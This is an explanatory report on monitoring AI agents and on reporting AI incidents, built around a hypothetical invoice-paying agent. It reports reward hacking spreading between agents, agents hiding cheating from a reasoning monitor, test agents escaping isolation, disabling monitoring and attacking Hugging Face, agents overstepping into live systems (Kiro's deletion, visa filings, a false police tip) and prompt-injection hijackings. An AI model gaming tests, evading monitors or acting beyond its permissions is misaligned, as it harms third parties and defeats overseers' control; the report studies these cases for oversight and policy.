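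Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools and undo actions that have not yet taken effect. The person who answers the alarm should be able to suspend the agent without asking permission, but restarting it should require a second person. A false alarm then causes only a delay, and a manager under pressure to pay suppliers cannot restart a faulty agent alone.

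Full suspension is hard to keep up, however, because the clerks cannot process 2,000 payments a day by hand, so the response plan needs intermediate steps. The company could hold only the affected payments, such as those to suppliers with a new invoice layout, or temporarily lower the threshold for human approval. It should decide on these steps in advance, because they are hard to design well once an alarm has been raised.

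### Before a new version acts

A model update is the one source of drift with a known date, provided the vendor announces it. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with rapid releases and to ensure they could monitor new features before using them.

The first step is to retest the new version on invoices that people have already checked. Thirty days of sampled checks provide 3,000 of these. The new version can process them all without making payments, and a program can compare its results with the verified answers, so people need to review only the mismatches. But this test cannot show how the new version will handle invoice layouts that appear later.

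The second step is to run the new version alongside the old one, on the same live invoices but without permission to pay. If the old version makes two errors a day, the new one makes six, and they never err on the same invoice, they will disagree eight times a day. A clerk can settle these disagreements in 80 minutes a day. After ten days, the new version will have been wrong in about 60 of 80 disagreements and the old one in about 20, which is far clearer evidence than 3,000 random checks provide. The clerk's time costs about €530 for the ten days.

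The method is this efficient because it directs people to the few invoices where at least one version must be wrong. It misses errors that both versions make in the same way, and the vendor has to keep the old version running for a while. It also works better for payments than for customer service, where two different replies may both be fine.

Jenkins and colleagues also ask which changes should require fresh approval. New instructions and new tools can alter an agent as much as a new model can, so the same two steps should apply to them.

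### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour can also change because of what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The design of every experiment was fixed in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems and could run a set of tests on their code. One test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests, and agents could stop and report the fault. Agents that wrote code to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

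Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

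Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The timing of warnings also mattered a lot. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record already marked as accepted.

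Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest. The amount of cheating depended heavily on the task. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

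The 94% figure does not predict what would happen at the invoice company. Most of the agents ran one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the task left agents no honest way to pass. Ordinary work is rarely like that, but it can be. For example, if an invoice doesn't match its order, an agent can get the payment through by changing the order.

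If the payment history then lists that invoice as paid, other agents may treat it as an example to follow. The company should compare payments with a copy of the orders that no agent can edit. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. Deleting rejected attempts to cheat from the shared record also seems sensible, but Vaid leaves that to future research.

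### AI that monitors AI

People cannot read everything that agents do, so companies use other AI models to do some of the reading, which could save a lot of money. For example, a monitor might check all 2,000 payments a day and flag 90% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones. Clerks would then get about 22 flagged payments a day, of which two would actually be wrong. In five days they would confirm about 9 errors without drift, or 27 if drift had tripled the error rate, so the company would notice the change within a week. The clerks' time would cost about €36,000 a year.

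The assumed 90% is the weak point. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A monitor that misreads a new invoice layout just as the agent does will pass all the resulting errors, and the number of flags will still look normal. Using a different developer's model as the monitor helps somewhat, but the company still needs people to check a random sample of the payments the monitor did not flag, because nothing else measures what it misses.

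Models may also behave differently when they are watched, a concern that recurs in the literature Rao and colleagues reviewed. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained agents to avoid setting off a monitor that read their written reasoning. When this training was strong, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they meant to. A company that uses a monitor's alerts to tune its agent risks the same result. It is safer to use the alerts to tighten permissions or correct instructions, and to judge the agent on outcomes such as the money that left the account.

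### The people in the logs

A log detailed enough to explain every payment also contains a lot of personal information. The invoice company's log would hold the names and bank accounts of self-employed suppliers and record each clerk's decisions to the second. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the records that make an agent accountable can also become surveillance. Their example is a medical agent whose mistakes must be traceable through records full of intimate details about patients.

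They suggest keeping logs in layers, each with its own access rules and storage time. At the invoice company, a first layer could hold payment numbers, amounts, versions and times, which is enough for most monitoring. A second layer would hold the invoices and messages themselves, and only a few people investigating an incident could open it. Removing names would not make the first layer anonymous because, as Rao and colleagues note, timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help identify its user.

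Deleting data early protects people but can defeat the purpose of the log. With 100 checks a day, the company may need 30 working days to notice a drift, or 60 if the first period misses it. If it deletes the detailed layer after a month, the invoices that would explain the drift will be gone. To allow for its own detection time, the company would have to keep that layer for at least about three months, and evidence of incidents for longer.

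A company that plants false invoices to test its reviewers obtains a catch rate for every clerk, which gives employees a further reason to worry. The company should tell clerks in advance that it runs such tests, and it would do better to use the results to set workloads than to rank people. Clerks who expect punishment for a missed error will reject doubtful payments to be safe, so their catch rates will reflect their caution.

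### Whether monitoring creates liability

Some companies may choose not to monitor their agents because they think it is legally safer. A company that monitors its agent will sooner or later have a record showing that it knew of a problem, and an injured party may obtain that record in court. Knowing about a danger and failing to stop it usually looks worse than not knowing.

There is some evidence that companies have an incentive to avoid monitoring. Participants in the NIST workshops described a lack of reasons to report incidents and said some parties gain by withholding information that would be useful to others. These remarks concern sharing information more than collecting it, and they do not show how many companies avoid monitoring.

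The argument is weak for the invoice company. Reed and colleagues explain that responsibility for a tool that fails depends on whether the failure was foreseeable and what precautions the user took. An agent may foreseeably get worse after an update, so failing to monitor it could itself count as a missing precaution. Records can also help the company, for example by showing that the errors began on the day the vendor changed the model. The suppliers will find many of the errors anyway. If nobody notices that the error rate has tripled, the company makes 1,000 extra wrong payments a year, which outweighs the benefit of having no record. For AI that the EU classifies as high-risk, the AI Act will in any case require records and monitoring after release.

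The argument is stronger where the victims cannot see the harm. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly ranks last receives the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants. If the employer doesn't check the rankings, perhaps nobody will, and the employer may well benefit from not checking. Advice will not change that incentive, so a legal duty to monitor or an outside audit is needed.

A company also makes its position worse if it collects warnings and ignores them. It should set only as many alerts as its staff can investigate and have someone record a decision on each, with a reason if the decision is to do nothing.

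Employees face a similar incentive on a smaller scale. The attackers reached one Binance engineer through a fake job interview. Segal told The Jerusalem Post that anyone deceived this way has a reason to stay silent, because reporting it means admitting to their employer that they were looking for another job. Segal did not know whether this happened at Binance. Segal proposes promising in advance that nobody who reports such a mistake will be punished for it. The invoice company could make the same promise to clerks who approve forged invoices, since an early report improves the chance of recovering the money.

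## What counts as an AI incident and who must be told

Once a clerk has reported a forged invoice, the company has to decide who else to tell, such as its bank, the supplier, the board, a regulator or its investors. Its legal duties depend largely on how the law classifies the event. The same failure can be an AI incident, a cyber incident and a data breach at once, or only one of these.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

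Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out definitions for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

1. injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
2. disruption of critical infrastructure
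3. violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
4. harm to property, communities or the environment

Financial loss counts as harm to property, so the invoice agent causes an AI incident whenever it loses money by paying a supplier twice. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of the four harms. For example, the overly powerful access token at PocketOS was a hazard long before an agent found it. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but didn't, such as when a clerk removes a duplicate payment from the 5 p.m. list.

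Serious incidents involve more severe forms of the same harms, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can add up to a serious one. The invoice agent's 500 errors a year might do so, although no single error would be a serious incident.

These definitions are deliberately broad, and Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide which events to address. Broad definitions suit a company's internal log, because a record of every wrong payment helps to reveal drift. They would be a poor test for when to tell outsiders, because the invoice company would have to send two notices a day.

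### AI incidents, cyber incidents and data breaches

The US government defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates security policies or the law. A data breach exposes personal information to someone who has no right to see it.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA added a further category, the control incident. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines it as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.) A control incident originates in the AI system, unlike a cyber incident, which targets an information system. If an attacker's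 hidden instructions lead the agent to act, the agencies don't treat the agent as the primary cause of a control incident, because someone did instruct it.

| Event at the invoice company | AI incident | Control incident | Cyber incident | Data breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a €6,200 invoice twice by mistake | Yes | No | No | No |
| A clerk removes the duplicate before the bank sends it | Near miss | No | No | No |
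| The agent finds a manager's password and raises its own payment limit, but makes no wrong payment | Hazard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to email self-employed suppliers' bank details to a stranger | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A thief steals a laptop that holds the same details | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A company that sends every AI failure to its security team will therefore miss the most common kind. In the first row, nobody attacked anything and the agent used only the access it had been given, so a procedure written for intrusions is little help.

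### A test case: the AWS outage of December 2025

In December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track spending stopped working in one region. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and it had decided to delete the environment and rebuild it. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it.

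A spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters, but Amazon disputes the cause. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It adds that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This fits its explanation fairly well, since a second reviewer would also stop a careless engineer, though The Decoder finds the measure hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem was simply user error.

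The dispute over the cause matters less under the OECD's approach, because an AI system can be linked to an incident directly or indirectly. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) includes system malfunctions among the direct links and operator errors, such as configuring the system incorrectly, among the indirect ones. So if an engineer gave Kiro too much access and Kiro used it to delete something, the event is linked to AI even on Amazon's version of the facts.

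It is harder to show that the outage caused one of the four harms. A tool for viewing cloud bills is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The outage was therefore a hazard, not an incident, unless a customer lost money because the data were missing for 13 hours. Whether it was also a control incident depends on whether the engineer's instructions to Kiro covered deletion, which neither account settles. The misconfiguration would not rule out a control incident, because NIST, NSA and CISA include an agent exploiting a human configuration error among their examples.

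A company can avoid this kind of argument in its own records by recording the harm separately from its causes and allowing several causes, as the framework by Perset and colleagues does. If a form allowed only one cause, an employee would have to choose between "AI" and "human error" even when both contributed.

### Who needs to know, and what they can do about it

Management needs to be told first because it can stop the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend agreeing on severity levels before an incident happens. The invoice company might log a single wrong payment and include it in a monthly count, but report 50 wrong payments in a day, or any loss above €250,000, to the finance director within the hour and to the chair of the board the same day.

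The bank and the affected suppliers come next, because they too can limit the damage. A supplier whose bank details have leaked can warn its own bank if it hears in time. Regulators can compare reports from many companies and order changes. Investors use the information to value the company. Telling the public is mainly useful when the company cannot identify the people affected, or when those people cannot notice the harm themselves.

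The notice also has to reach a person who can respond. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. After discovering the breach, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Outsiders may also struggle to reach the right person at a company, so NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. For example, a supplier that receives €8,000 it isn't owed should be able to tell someone in accounts payable.

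### The main reporting rules compared

The United States has no general law that makes companies report dangerous AI behaviour. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The main disclosure duties come from securities law, the EU's AI Act and a few US state laws.

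| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | US public companies | A cybersecurity incident that the company finds material to investors | Four business days after that finding | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Yes, on filing |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National authorities | Not automatically |
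| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | Not automatically |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | The state's emergency services office | Not automatically |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier AI developers | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | A new state office | Not automatically |

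Illinois has passed a law that sets the same 72-hour deadline and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The state laws and Article 55 apply only to companies that develop advanced models. A company that only uses an agent has no duties under them, however much damage the agent does.

The SEC rule applies to deployers that are public companies. Article 73 of the AI Act applies mainly to providers, but Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Once the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, this duty will cover an employer whose agent ranks job applicants.

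Data breach laws also apply to deployers, whether or not AI was involved. According to Merken and Scarcella, all 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal information. Under the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

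These rules may not cover even a large error. Suppose a fault at the invoice company sends €4 million to the wrong suppliers in one afternoon. Item 1.05 probably doesn't apply, because nobody broke into a system. The agent is probably not high-risk AI under the AI Act, the company isn't an AI developer, and no personal data leaked. None of the rules above would then require the company to tell anyone, although its contracts, its auditors or other parts of securities law might. If the agent instead emailed one self-employed supplier's bank details to a stranger, the company could have to report it within 72 hours.

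*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) criticises the RAISE Act for identifying the models it covers by the computing power and money used to train them. An agent's danger depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where it works, so a small model with access to a payment system can do more harm than a large one without it. Matias and Zhang also point out that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has little chance of seeing what goes wrong on other people's machines. They therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including deployers.

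### CB Financial: a report about an employee's AI tool

A rule that doesn't mention AI can still apply to a company that uses it, as it did to CB Financial Services, the parent of Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania. On 5 May 2026, Community Bank detected that an unauthorised AI application had exposed sensitive customer information. In *Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for 'Shadow AI'*, Ervine (2026) cites the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which explained that an employee had presumably used the tool to handle customer information more efficiently. "Shadow AI" means AI that staff use without their employer's permission.

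Two days later, CB Financial decided that the incident was material and reported it under Item 1.05. According to Wilson Sonsini's *"Shadow AI" Triggers First SEC Form 8-K for Unauthorized AI Use*, no company had previously filed under this item over unauthorised use of an AI tool. Companies have four business days to file, counted from the finding of materiality, not from detection. CB Financial made its finding on a Thursday, so it had until the following Wednesday, 13 May. A later finding means a later deadline, but the SEC's rules require companies to decide without unreasonable delay.

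There was no outside attacker. Wilson Sonsini stresses that an incident can be material without serious financial consequences if the exposed information is sensitive and extensive enough. The exposure was not a control incident, because a person chose to use the tool, and the application may not have been an agent. The filing also did not settle all of the company's obligations to others. Wilson Sonsini warns financial institutions that the same event can fall under state breach laws and federal banking guidance and lead to class actions.

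### OpenAI and Hugging Face: who was told

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's later complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, notified EU authorities and published a technical report on 26 August.

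OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but someone who read just OpenAI's statement would have been misled.

GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This is probably because most categories of incident in the state's law, SB 53, require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Someone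 could argue that this category fits, because the agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but the higher risk of catastrophe would be hard to prove. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by AI agents has yet clearly met the threshold in any of the three state laws.

The position in the EU is also uncertain. Fischer and Presta doubt that the attack was a "serious incident" under the AI Act, since it didn't cause death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. OpenAI reported the attack anyway, but the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. After OpenAI filed another report, about agents that had taken over a German website, a Commission spokesperson said such notices must explain what the company intends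 to do (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website*, 2026). OpenAI has said the industry has no established standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI also let METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The difference affects the remedy, because securing the answers would not stop agents looking for the scoring method. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed, and GovAI says the limited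 scope of such voluntary investigations has left important questions unanswered.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, even though the state's reporting law had not required a report. The complaint relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. According to Xinhua, it alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices.

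An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that OpenAI says in its defence that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

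The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court treated each of the 54 or more undisclosed incidents as a single violation, the penalty would be about $270,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. It could be far larger if the court counted each person the company misled. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and an order that OpenAI change its practices, which could cost the company much more.

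### Visa applications and the federal response

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that a model it was testing had applied for US visas. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that it filed one application in May and nineteen in August. All were incomplete. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

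Under the OECD's definitions, this was at most a hazard, because it is hard to name anyone the applications harmed. It was not a data breach and wouldn't count as a critical safety incident in California. Hoefer thinks it looks much like a control incident, because the model was told to stay in a practice environment but entered a live government process. Harm is a late sign of trouble in cases like this, and a check that caught the first application in May could have prevented the other nineteen.

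Anthropic's report quickly prompted a new White House demand, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The administration's AI task force told developers to report any incident with their models immediately and to remedy any harm without delay. Days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report escapes by AI agents, so it is uncertain what would happen to a developer that ignored the demand.

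NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices in the same week as Michael's appointment. The practices are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. The last three of the ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer adds that the agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting an agent. The agencies also created channels for sharing information about near misses.

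A short deadline may achieve little when a company is slow to detect an incident, as in another case that Anthropic disclosed. In July, one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A 72-hour deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would have shortened only the time between detection and notification, and detecting the tip sooner would have required better monitoring.

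### The case for mandatory reporting

Reports from many companies can reveal a problem that no single company would recognise. Suppose 200 companies use the same vendor's invoice agent, and a flaw in it has a 5% chance of causing a serious loss at each company in any year. One company would expect such a loss once in 20 years and might put it down to bad luck, but the 200 companies together would expect ten a year. The vendor could notice the pattern if customers complained, but it would have little reason to tell its other customers.

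*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, makes a broader version of this argument. Many risks of AI appear only once people use it in a particular setting, and companies know far more about these risks than regulators do. Without reports, lawmakers can't easily tell real dangers from speculative ones and may regulate the wrong things. Medicine and transport have used reporting systems for decades.

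Voluntary reporting also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. A company that describes its failures gets bad headlines, while a competitor with the same failures can keep quiet. Requiring both to report would remove at least part of that disadvantage.

### Objections, and what aviation does about them

The most practical objection is the volume of reports. If 1,000 companies like the invoice company had to report every AI incident in the OECD's sense, a regulator would receive 500,000 reports a year. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 42 full-time officials, and most of the reports would describe ordinary payment errors. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or vague rules can discourage companies from taking part or fill the system with poor data. They propose starting with a duty to report a few narrowly defined, severe events and a voluntary channel for the rest.

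The state laws show the opposite danger, since a threshold can be set too high to capture the events that alarmed governments. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would cover both the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications, but "near miss" is a vague basis for a legal duty. A more workable trigger might be an agent's conduct, such as entering or acting on an outsider's system without permission. That is easier to establish than a plausible risk of harm, and it would exclude the invoice agent's duplicate payments.

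Companies also fear that their reports will be used against them in court. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. California's lawsuit gives this fear some support, since the complaint, according to Boone, cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. But the lawsuit also gives companies a reason to disclose more, because one of its main allegations is that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public.

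Aviation deals with this problem by separating learning from punishment. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue and prove the facts with other evidence.

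*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries and treats several of these features as choices for lawmakers, including whether a regulator or another agency runs the system and whether reporters stay anonymous. Anonymity would work better for the thousands of deployers that could report payment errors than for the handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. A report about 700 agents attacking a platform, for example, would identify OpenAI even without its name. Legal protection for their reports would help these developers more than anonymity. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would limit the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly.

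Protecting incident reports can also shield a company that was careless. The aviation rules limit this risk by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes, and AI rules could do the same. If the invoice company reported a leak of suppliers' bank details, a court could refuse to admit the report as evidence but still let suppliers obtain the logs and claim their losses.

When a company describes its own failure, it chooses what to look into. Independent investigation would address this weakness. GovAI proposes requiring outside investigators for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, specifying which data developers must preserve, and checking that developers make the repairs they promise. However, Matias and Zhang warn that some models have incentives to mislead the people who test or investigate them, and that there is no reliable scientific way yet to minimise this.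 They add that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong rules on investigators' conflicts of interest.

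## What companies disclose in practice

Few laws require a company to disclose an AI incident, but companies listed in the United States must tell investors about their important risks. Their filings are public, and two studies in the autumn of 2026 compared them with incidents reported in the press. Both found that companies often warn about AI in general terms but very rarely report that a particular system has failed.

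### Warning of a risk and reporting an event

US companies send the securities regulator, the SEC, three main kinds of filing.

| Filing | When | Where AI may appear |
|---|---|---|
| Form 10-K | Once a year | The description of the business, the risk factors, legal proceedings and the accounts |
| Form 10-Q | After each of the other three quarters | Interim accounts, new legal proceedings and important changes to the risk factors |
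| Form 8-K | Within days of certain events | Events on a fixed list, such as a material cyber incident, and others the company chooses to report; AI failures are not on the list |

A risk factor describes a kind of event that could happen, while an event report describes one that has happened. Suppose the invoice company is listed in New York. It could state as a risk factor that its AI tools may make payment errors, and repeat that sentence every year whether its agent makes five errors or 500. An event report would state, for example, that a fault sent €4 million to the wrong suppliers on 3 March.

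The test for both is financial materiality, meaning importance to a reasonable investor. For uncertain events, materiality depends on how likely the event is and how much it would cost. A 2% chance of losing €100 million may therefore be material, while a near-certain loss of €50,000 is not.

A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) explains that the SEC has settled charges of this kind with Facebook and others. Investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main US anti-fraud rule, though the SEC can still enforce the duty to disclose. So if the invoice company lost the €4 million and then wrote only that errors "could" happen, it might be more exposed to lawsuits than if it had left the subject out. US courts disagree about how far this exposure extends.

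### Whose harm counts

Financial materiality covers harm to other people only when it matters to the company's investors. If a late payment leaves a self-employed supplier unable to pay the rent, investors have little reason to care unless the supplier sues or many suppliers leave. Impact materiality covers the effects of the company's activities on other people, whatever they cost the company. Under double materiality, companies must disclose both kinds of risk. The EU's sustainability reporting standards use double materiality, but none of their ten topics deals specifically with AI.

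Supporters of the financial test argue that it should capture serious harm to others, because such harm eventually comes back to the company as fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether harm from AI does come back to companies in this way.

### What companies had disclosed before 1,901 incidents

They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI in at least one incident. They sorted the incidents and the AI risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and false information. They excluded 6,771 incidents that involved no company that files with the SEC and 329 that lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident. For the remaining 1,901, they checked whether the company had disclosed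 that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

| Before the incident | In the next filing | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Disclosed | 845 | 44.5% |
| Not disclosed | Disclosed | 99 | 5.2% |
| Disclosed | Not disclosed | 7 | 0.4% |
| Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already listed harmful content among its AI risks, so this risk counts as disclosed both before and after the incident. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident.

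Coverage depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks on the AI. They did so for 2% of social system harms (four of 169 incidents), such as disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power. Discrimination and privacy fell in between, at less than half.

Although the overall figure is one half, the share of incidents that were of a type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure of social system harms hardly improved, with companies leaving out 99% of them before 2024 and 96% afterwards.

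Companies that only deployed an AI system were the least likely to have disclosed the type of risk beforehand. They had done so in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that only provided the system. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. These warnings can miss risks specific to AI, such as a vendor changing the model without telling the deployer.

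Companies reported actual events much less often than they warned of risks. They themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). After another 23, they revised a warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. In April 2026, for example, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them take over the accounts. Meta had warned in its January annual filing of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". In its next quarterly filing, it expanded the passage on agents but did not mention the attacks. That filing came 13 days after the attacks began, so Meta may not yet have known how serious they were. The study still counts the incident as disclosed, because it matches types of risk rather than specific events.

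### How far to trust the matching

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and relevant passage, a smaller Claude model repeated part of the work, and a person checked 100 incidents and 100 passages. Cohen's kappa between Opus and the person was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages. On this measure, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Two Claude models also compared 94 disclosed incidents with the matching passages, and each judged that the passage described the kind of harm that occurred in 89 of them. All these models come from one developer and may make some of the same mistakes, so the human checks are stronger evidence.

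The matching is lenient toward companies. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations, the incident counted as disclosed because Microsoft had written that "AI algorithms may be flawed". Almost half of the valid matches in the sample relied on similarly general statements.

The result for social system harms depends partly on how finely the researchers sorted the harms. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of these harms that companies never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%, because a warning about wrong chatbot answers then also counts as a warning about damage to the news media. The share for system failures is 33% either way, so a gap remains even with the broad categories.

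The matching also can't show whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or the company kept the cost quiet. The study leaves out private companies, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Because the databases rely on press coverage, five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. The study therefore describes large technology companies much better than ordinary businesses that use an agent to handle invoices.

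### Looking for the incident itself

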